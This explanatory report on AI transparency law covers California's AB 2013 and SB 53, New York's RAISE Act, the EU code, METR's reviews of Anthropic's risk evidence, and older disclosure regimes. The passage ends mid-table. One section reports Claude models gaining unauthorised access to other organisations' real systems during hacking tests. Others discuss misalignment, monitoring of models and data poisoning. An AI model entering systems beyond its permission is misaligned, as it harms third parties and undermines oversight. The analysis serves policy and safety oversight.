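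**Distillation** means training one model on another's outputs. A rival can do this with access to the model alone, so withholding documents such as the model card does little to prevent it. The risk of distillation is a stronger reason to withhold a model's full reasoning, which gives a copier more to learn from than short answers do. Disclosure can also expose copying, so a company that has distilled a rival's model has a reason to be vague about AI-generated data in its EU training-data summary.

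The risk of **misuse** justifies withholding details that would help an attacker more than anyone else, such as a flaw the company has not yet fixed. Some information helps both attackers and people checking a model's safety. Hattingh notes that information about data sources lets outsiders assess the risk of data poisoning, in which someone plants material to make a model behave unsafely. An attacker could also use a precise list of sources to choose where to plant that material. Broad categories of data would give the attacker little help, and a company can often publish a security flaw safely after fixing it.

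**Privacy** is a good reason not to publish training data or users' conversations, but companies can disclose in a summary that the data includes medical records without exposing any patient. Secrecy can also hide privacy violations. In July 2026, two AI policy organisations and a group of researchers told the court hearing xAI's appeal that undisclosed training data can conceal personal information and illegal material, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

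**Cost** is a bigger burden for small firms because much of it is fixed. If a disclosure takes $50,000 of staff time, that is 5% of annual revenue for a firm that makes $1 million and 0.005% for one that makes $1 billion. California's AB 2013 has no size threshold (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed another California bill, A.B. 412, partly because of the threat to small developers. In *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, Mullin (2025) welcomed the bill's delay.

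Small developers can still disclose well, as the grades for EU training data summaries show. The harder problem is that a small firm may not have the information it is required to disclose. For example, the software company that adapts a model for the bank may count as a developer under AB 2013 without knowing what the original developer trained it on. Lawmakers can exempt small firms or require disclosure from whoever has the information.

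### Is forced disclosure compelled speech?

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, and companies can invoke it too. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards that courts apply to disclosure laws, and the choice of standard often decides the case.

| Standard | Where it applies | What the law must satisfy |
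|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone says | It is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws survive |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Commercial speech | It directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | Factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | It is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome; most laws survive |

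xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, days before the law took effect. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He found that the summaries are probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI models. He rejected xAI's argument that California was trying to influence what its models say, since nothing in the law requires companies to report on bias or change their outputs.

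Bernal was inclined to see the required information as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" under that tougher test, but not a likelihood, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He added that later evidence might show that high-level summaries are of limited use to consumers.

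Vaguer summaries reveal less to rivals but also give consumers less information, which puts California in an awkward position. The broad statements from OpenAI and Anthropic weaken xAI's trade-secret claim but support its argument that the law achieves little. Experiments on whether people can use the summaries would therefore matter to courts as well as policymakers.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. It wants strict scrutiny and argues that "consumer curiosity" does not justify the law, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California replies that facts that help people compare products are "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The judges heard the case on 18 November 2026,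 and one of them, Danielle Forrest, asked where the state's power to demand information would end. They had not published a decision by 28 November, so Bernal's ruling is the latest, and companies must still comply with AB 2013. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law for now.

Nine days before that hearing, another Ninth Circuit panel ruled on two California climate disclosure laws. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains how it divided them:

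- **A company's own emissions, including those from the energy it buys:** the panel applied intermediate scrutiny and let the duty stand.
- **Emissions by suppliers and customers:** the panel applied strict scrutiny and found the duty probably unconstitutional, partly because companies would have to rely on other people's data or on estimates.
- **Financial risks from climate change:** the panel applied strict scrutiny and found the duty probably unconstitutional, because companies would have to make predictions and value judgements on a contested subject.

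This ruling is also preliminary, and either side may ask the full court to rehear the appeal, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). But the panel's reasoning seems to favour AB 2013, which mostly requires a company to disclose its own actions, such as when it collected data and whether it paid for it. The panel also accepted that giving investors accurate information is a substantial interest, which should help California argue the same for consumers. AB 2013 looks weaker where it might require a downstream developer to describe someone else's training data.

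Laws on catastrophic risk, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, could be more exposed to legal challenge, because a company that assesses how its models might cause a disaster is making predictions, much like one assessing its climate risk. Hattingh does expect these laws to resist trade-secret claims better than AB 2013, because the public interest is more obvious and they exempt trade secrets. Lawmakers can reduce the exposure by asking for facts, such as which tests a company ran and the results. Sokhansanj and Arnold similarly advise them to ask for facts about products rather than judgements on contested issues.

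### Telling a regulator instead of the public

A company can give information to a regulator or auditor in confidence. Developers of general-purpose models, for example, must do this when the EU's AI Office asks for technical details. California's SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, and the state must leave those secrets out of its own reports.

Confidential disclosure largely resolves the objections about trade secrets and misuse, as long as the recipient keeps the information safe. It also lets an auditor examine personal data that no company should publish. It helps less with cost, because a regulator may ask for more detail than a public summary would contain. It also doesn't settle the constitutional question. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required online services to prepare confidential reports on risks to children, because the law made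 companies give opinions about harmful content.

Confidentiality protects a company from copyright claims mainly by preventing copyright owners from learning what material it used. The novelist gains nothing if the AI Office knows which sites a company scraped but cannot tell her. If a regulator receives the loan assistant's error rates privately, it may be able to order improvements, but the bank still can't compare suppliers, so the market pressure in Grossman and Milgrom's argument disappears.

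The public also loses the chance to notice what officials miss. Hattingh compares training data to an ingredient that people discover is toxic only after they learn it is in the product. A regulator with a small staff will mostly look for dangers it already knows about, while journalists, researchers and competitors may ask different questions. If the regulator does nothing, outsiders may not find out whether it had a good reason.

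Some arrangements preserve part of the benefit of both disclosure and secrecy. An auditor could examine the data in confidence and publish its conclusions, including whether the company's public summary is accurate. A company could also tell website owners, on request, whether it scraped their domain, which the European Commission already recommends. This wouldn't require publishing the whole list, but the company would have to verify that each person asking owns the domain, or a rival could rebuild the list by asking about one domain after another. Where a law lets companies redact trade secrets, someone independent should see the full text, because otherwise the company alone decides what counts as a secret.

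## What must companies reveal about dangerous capabilities, and who can check it?

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish how they test their models for catastrophic dangers and what they do about those dangers. New York will follow in January 2027, and the European Union collects similar information mainly for its regulator. Most of this information comes from the companies' own tests, and few outsiders have seen enough to judge it. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed one company's account in October 2026. It agreed that the risk was low but found the evidence inadequate.

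### Three sets of rules

California's SB 53 covers a narrow class of disasters. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. This definition excludes other large-scale harms, such as a loan assistant wrongly refusing a million borrowers.

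| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Published July 2025; EU enforcement of the underlying law since 2 August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same computation threshold, with the heaviest duties on large developers | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
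| Public | Safety framework; a report with each new frontier model | Safety framework; a report with each new frontier model | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce the risks |
| Confidential | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports to the state | Full framework, full model reports, incident reports |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
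| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the underlying law |

According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe its approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses outside evaluators. The developer must then follow that framework. Because the law sets no minimum level of safety, companies have a reason to promise little and so avoid the penalties the state can seek when a company breaks a strict promise.

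The report that accompanies a new model must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A developer may lawfully report that no outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must generally describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

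The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, which apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also publish a basic report, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to publish one.

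New York passed a stricter law, then amended it in March 2026 to match California's more closely. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the $1 million cap. The main differences from California's law are New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents and its regulator. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the state's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to make rules as well as enforce them, so the requirements could become more detailed without another vote in the legislature. Developers will also have to file disclosures with the state, according to Davis Polk.

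The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can follow it to comply with Article 55 of the AI Act, which is mandatory. The chapter covers weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories give the AI Office a detailed report on each model when they put it on the market. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of the code, though Article 55 still binds it.

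The penalties differ far more than the duties do. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, a $1 million penalty is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU maximum is 3%, or $300 million.

### Which models are over the threshold?

California and New York both use the amount of computation used to train a model to decide whether it is dangerous enough to regulate. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training computation had typically been too high.

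It would be easy to conclude that SB 53 does not apply to most of Anthropic's models, but that depends on how Kaplan counted. The statutory total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model. New York counts in the same way, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. Suppose that a company trains a model like this:

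| Stage | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | 7 × 10²⁵ | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning before release | 2 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ |
| Further training for a new version | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |

The first release is below the threshold and the second is above it, although the company used only a fifth of the threshold amount of computation on the new version. The models Kaplan described are not frontier models under SB 53 if his figures cover everything in the running total, but some of those models may be if the figures leave out work on earlier models. The statute does not mention computation used to generate training data, or used on a larger model whose outputs a smaller one learns from, so whether that computation counts is an open question.

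Even if most Claude models are below the threshold, SB 53 covers Anthropic if it has ever trained, or started to train, one model above it. Kaplan's word "most" suggests that it has. Anthropic would then have to publish a framework and protect whistleblowers. But the framework only has to apply to frontier models, and the company only has to publish release reports and report incidents for those models. For other models, SB 53 encourages disclosure but doesn't require it. Anthropic has published long system cards anyway, but a company that wanted to say less about an efficient and dangerous model could lawfully do so.

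Under California's law, a company that has never crossed the computation threshold has no duties, however capable its models are. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, so this gap will probably widen. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, a model that would have taken 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in one year would take 5 × 10²⁵ in the next. The model would be just as dangerous, but California's law would no longer cover it. The EU would still presume that it poses systemic risk, since the EU's threshold is ten times lower, and the European Commission can also designate models that took less computation.

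Computation still has advantages as a trigger. A company can estimate it before training begins, while nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it, and a test can miss dangerous abilities. But outsiders cannot measure computation, and Kaplan's remark about public estimates suggests that their estimates have been inaccurate. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions. The department must consider, among other things, whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

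### Models used only inside a company

A developer may use its best model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, and the public has little legal right to know about it. An unreleased model could still be stolen, sabotage the company's own safety research or help build a more powerful successor.

Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report only once it makes a model available to others, and giving the model to an outside evaluator does not count. A large developer must describe its general approach to internal use in its framework. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. In the EU, Recital 97 of the AI Act suggests that a model used only for internal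 processes is not on the market if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights.

Anthropic disclosed more than this in August 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covered an unreleased system it called Model 2, slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, the company's strongest released model at the time. The trade press reported the disclosure, for example in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Without the report, outsiders would probably not have known the model existed.

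That disclosure was Anthropic's choice, and its legal commitments are weaker. The company has two safety documents, its older Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate "frontier compliance framework". In criticisms reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the second document has no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Both can be right. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how a company manages the risks of internal use, and a description without firm commitments may well satisfy that requirement while leaving the attorney general nothing to enforce.

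### The first year of compliance

Most of the leading developers had published frameworks voluntarily before SB 53 required it. It is harder to establish whether they follow them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), and that OpenAI had not put them in place. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It said it was confident that it had complied.

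A company that writes its own rules can write them loosely, and may then argue that unclear wording should be read in its favor. A court could decide what OpenAI's framework meant, but only if the attorney general sued. California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. The first public statistics on incidents, anonymous and aggregated, are not due until 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, which included questions about their safety practices. No fine is publicly known to have followed.

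The duty to report incidents may produce few reports, because SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" so narrowly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, which the company found that year, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of hacking ability. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test connected to the internet. These cases do not seem to fit any of the four types of incident that SB 53 recognises.

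| Type of incident under SB 53 | Do Anthropic's cases fit? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (its internal numerical values), causing death or injury | No, Claude entered other organisations' systems |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | Apparently not, since there was no sign of harm on that scale |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No sign of injuries |
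| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably not, since the cause was a faulty test set-up |

The definition therefore misses events that regulators would surely want to know about. It mostly covers cases where someone has already been hurt, whereas aviation regulators also collect reports of near misses. Anthropic told the affected organisations and the public, but a company that did not disclose similar cases might not have broken SB 53.

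These cases also show how easily a developer can overlook its own incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests and found three cases, which it disclosed on 30 July. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a batch that the search had missed and found a fourth case, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. Having to prepare transcripts for an outside reviewer helped Anthropic uncover the fourth case before METR had read any of them.

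State duties may also be short-lived. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic, which supported SB 53, shared a draft bill with Congress that would have replaced significant parts of state law. The draft also had stronger provisions, but Mowshowitz doubted that passing it was better than passing nothing.

### Employees who report dangers

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These provisions protect employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate, but not those who go to a newspaper.

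Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anyone who uses it gets monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's directors and officers see the reports every quarter, except any who are accused in a report. If an employee sues and shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, a demanding standard that should make companies cautious.

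The weak point of the special protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who happens to see that the company has switched off a safeguard would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but not necessarily reports of conduct that is dangerous but lawful. One provision, though, is wider than the rest of the act and lets an employee of a frontier developer report dangers from any of the developer's foundation models, including those below the computation threshold.

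### What METR found at Anthropic

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argued that misaligned models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. According to the report, the models probably could not do much harm without anyone noticing, and severe misalignment that Anthropic had failed to detect was very unlikely. If a model did misbehave, the report argued, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage. The report also included a review of this argument by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so the review was not independent.

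METR published its own assessment on 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

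The reason for agreement matters as much as the verdict, because safeguards matter little when a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe but matter more with each more capable model. The report covered models as of 15 July. Anthropic had already released Fable 5.1 by the time the review appeared, and released Fable 5.2 three weeks later.

The reviewers read an internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who carefully read all the public evidence could therefore still have been too optimistic about the safeguards. Anthropic may have had good reasons for each deletion, but the public would know only from the reviewers' remark that the deletions had made the monitoring look stronger.

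Jurkovic and colleagues say at the top of their review that it was "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. They could judge the company's account of its evidence but could not inspect the underlying records. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part but did neither, and the reviewers say their conclusions did not change during the company's review. Even an unused veto can distort what the public learns, because reviewers may soften their wording in advance. Readers also cannot tell how many unfavourable reviews were never published.

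METR had reached a similar verdict before. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a survey of how people at the company used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. It also expected Anthropic to revise the public report, which suggests that outside review can improve a document even when the conclusion stays the same.

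### More access, more redaction

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026). Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see that material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

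The first results, on 5 November, concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

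The light review, based on one document, appeared in full, while the thorough one appeared without most of its best evidence. This is understandable, because a reviewer who sees more secrets has more to leave out. The public still learned conclusions from the thorough review that it would not otherwise have had, but readers had to take more on trust.

The new access did reveal a difference between two versions of the same document. In the public version, from August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the version that METR read gave a central estimate only slightly under two. Anthropic added there that the true figure could plausibly be higher, although it considered an overestimate more likely than an underestimate. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators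 implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public statement accurately summarized the central estimate, so it would be hard to challenge under SB 53's ban on misleading statements. But it left out how close and how uncertain the estimate was. Those details matter because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

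Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives three reasons. First, competitors learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately is legally and socially difficult. Second, scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from moving quickly, need evidence to help set standards. Third, published evidence lets people judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to hire a friendly one and publish only the verdict.

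By that measure, the November assessment fell well short. An evaluator could partly make up for unpublished evidence by describing what kind of evidence it is and how much it affected each conclusion, as METR did in a table. Another option is to publish the evidence later, once rivals could no longer gain much from it. Information about how a company sped up its research in October 2026 may be worth little to competitors two years later, but it would still let outsiders check whether METR's judgement was sound.

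### Who pays, who can leave and who can stop the review

Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how AI tests can mislead. It says they must also be independent, which means they should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. The independence standard will be harder to apply to Accenture, which has had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025.

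In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has too few people for the task, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

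The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. METR has no legal right of access, unlike the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, to whom Amodei has compared embedded evaluators. A bank that dislikes a supervisor's findings cannot end the visit, but Anthropic can end METR's access, and METR cannot order the company to do anything. METR's main power is to publish, or to say publicly that it has been shut out.

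METR's record on independence is better than Gyges's argument would predict, since it has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in public. Close ties could still affect which questions its staff think of asking, and readers of the finished reviews would not be able to see this. Six people cannot read a meaningful share of 481 million transcripts, so they will depend on automated searches and on Anthropic to tell them where to look.

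In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). An evaluator that can compare companies depends less on any one of them and can notice when one lacks a safeguard that the others consider routine.

### Auditors by 31 December

The White House wants outside checks at more companies. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments made with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. Minimum standards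 for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The accord could fill a gap in California's SB 53, which requires companies to disclose whether they used outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. It also covers Meta, which did not sign the EU code. But it is voluntary, and hiring an auditor is a small step. The benefit to the public will depend on what the auditor may see and publish, and whether the company can dismiss it for an unwelcome finding.

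The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the companies are due to hire auditors a month before audit standards exist. For some questions, there may be no usable standard for years. Cotra argues that the science of how people could lose control of AI is so immature, and companies' claims about it so imprecise, that nobody can cleanly verify or refute those claims. She thinks outsiders should first investigate and produce evidence, as scientists do, and that standards should be based on what they find.

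Her argument applies best to broad claims, such as "the risk of misalignment is low". An auditor who certified that claim would be lending authority to a guess. But a competent auditor could check ordinary factual claims in January: whether a company's monitoring ran on all the systems it was supposed to cover, whether the company carried out the tests listed in its framework, and whether the redacted parts of a report would change a reader's conclusions. An auditor could also add up the computation used to build each Claude model and confirm which models' totals exceed 10²⁶ operations, without publishing the figures.

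## When has disclosure changed what organisations do?

Disclosure has most clearly changed organisations' behaviour when outsiders could compare them on a simple measure and a bad result harmed them. Restaurant grades in Los Angeles are the most famous success, but the evidence for them is weaker than it once seemed. In AI, one public comparison led three companies to fix much of a serious flaw within months. But a New York law on hiring tools produced very few of the reports it was meant to.

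### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. The county already inspected restaurants, and in January 1998 it began giving each one a grade card to put in its window: A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, B for 80 to 89, and C for 70 to 79. Cities within the county could make display compulsory, and most did within a year.

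In 2003 Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, reported three effects, the first two from a sample of 13,544 restaurants:

- Inspection scores rose by 5.3% where display was compulsory.
- Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Before the cards, changes in a restaurant's score had not affected its revenue.
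- Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

The hospital figures were crucial because the higher scores could have come from more lenient inspectors. An inspector who knows that a B will cost the owner money may be tempted to add the points needed for an A. The share of restaurants with an A grew from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project, but that too could reflect cleaner kitchens or more lenient marking.

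To estimate the effect on health, Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, using other digestive illnesses as a second comparison. The basic calculation is:

effect = change in Los Angeles − change in the rest of California

This comparison works only if illness would have followed the same trend in both places without the grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the trends would have differed. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and saw that one of the state's largest salmonella outbreaks had hit Southern California before grading began. As the outbreak faded, admissions fell across the region. They applied the original method to Southern California counties that had not introduced grades and found almost the same apparent effect there. The effect disappeared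 when they compared Los Angeles with those counties using a more complete model.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their original conclusion but acknowledged that the fall in Los Angeles was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California. Restaurant chains might have cleaned up their kitchens in neighbouring counties too, which would hide a real effect, but the comparison cannot distinguish that from no effect.

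The reanalysis does not rule out that the grades prevented illness. A few outbreaks cause most of the admissions, so random variation could hide even a large benefit, as Ho and colleagues noted in an earlier version of their paper. They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so customers still seem to have responded to the grades, but nobody knows how much cleaner the kitchens became. Nearly 30 jurisdictions have adopted restaurant grading since the 2003 study, and people cited its illness finding in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

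More recent work suggests that it matters where the information appears. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes what happened when the review site Yelp began showing San Francisco's existing hygiene scores to people choosing where to eat. Purchase intentions fell by 12% for restaurants with low scores, relative to those with higher ones. A prominent alert on the pages of the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second one.

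### Pollution, calories and report cards

The US Toxics Release Inventory has required industrial plants to report their releases of listed chemicals since the late 1980s. Hamilton (1995) found that 436 publicly traded companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. Konar and Cohen (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Reported releases fell by nearly half in roughly the first decade.

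It is hard to say how much of that fall the inventory caused. Every large plant in the covered industries had to report, so there was no obvious comparison group, and Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. The plants supplied their own figures, and De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) found that, for some chemicals, government air monitors did not show the large cuts that plants reported. The share price results are better evidence, because they show that investors reacted to the disclosure on a particular day and that the companies whose shares fell most responded.

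Calorie labels have had a smaller effect on customers. New York City required chains to post calories in 2008. Bollinger, Leslie and Sorensen (2011) compared purchases at Starbucks there with purchases in Boston and Philadelphia, which had no such rule. Calories per transaction fell by 6%, and Starbucks lost no revenue on average. A 2025 Cochrane review estimated the average effect of calorie labels at 1.8%, or about 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal.

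Calorie labels may have influenced restaurants more than customers. Grummon and colleagues (2021) found that new dishes at large US chains had about 25% fewer calories after national labelling began in 2018 than before. The chains did not change their existing dishes, and the study had no comparison group, so other trends may explain part of the difference. If the labels were responsible, a survey of diners would have missed most of their benefit.

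Publishing a measure can also encourage organisations to improve it in harmful ways. Ho and colleagues cite Dranove and colleagues' 2003 study of heart surgery report cards, which concluded that the cards left patients worse off overall because of how hospitals selected patients. A surgeon can lower her death rate by operating better or by turning away the sickest people. Similarly, a bank required to publish its loan assistant's error rate could lower it by not using the assistant for applicants with unusual incomes, who might then wait weeks for a decision.

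### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

Disclosure can even make behaviour worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jar closely suggested a figure to them. The researchers paid some advisers when the people's estimates were accurate and others when they were high.

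| How the adviser earned money | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16 | $14 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20 | $17 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24 | $18 |

When the conflict was disclosed, advisers exaggerated by about $4 more. The people they advised became more sceptical but discounted the advice by only about $3 more, so their estimates were higher than those of people who did not know about the conflict.

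Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate to compensate for the scepticism they expect, and they may feel less guilty because they have warned the other person. The experiment was artificial, since the advisers had no reputation to protect and would not meet the same people again. But many customers are in a similar position to the people being advised. If a bank discloses that it earns commission on insurance its assistant recommends, a customer still cannot tell how far the commission has distorted a particular recommendation, and the bank may feel freer to push the product.

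### Naming companies whose face analysis failed

In AI, the clearest success came from outsiders who tested products and published the results. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems that classify people in photographs as male or female. The systems misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In December 2017, the researchers sent the results to IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company behind Face++, without naming the companies in the paper. They published the names in February 2018.

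IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and the other two companies took about 190 days. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two more companies. The gap in the table is the difference between a system's error rates for the groups it handled worst and best.

| Company | Named in the first study | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 | Overall error, August 2018 |
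|---|---|---|---|---|
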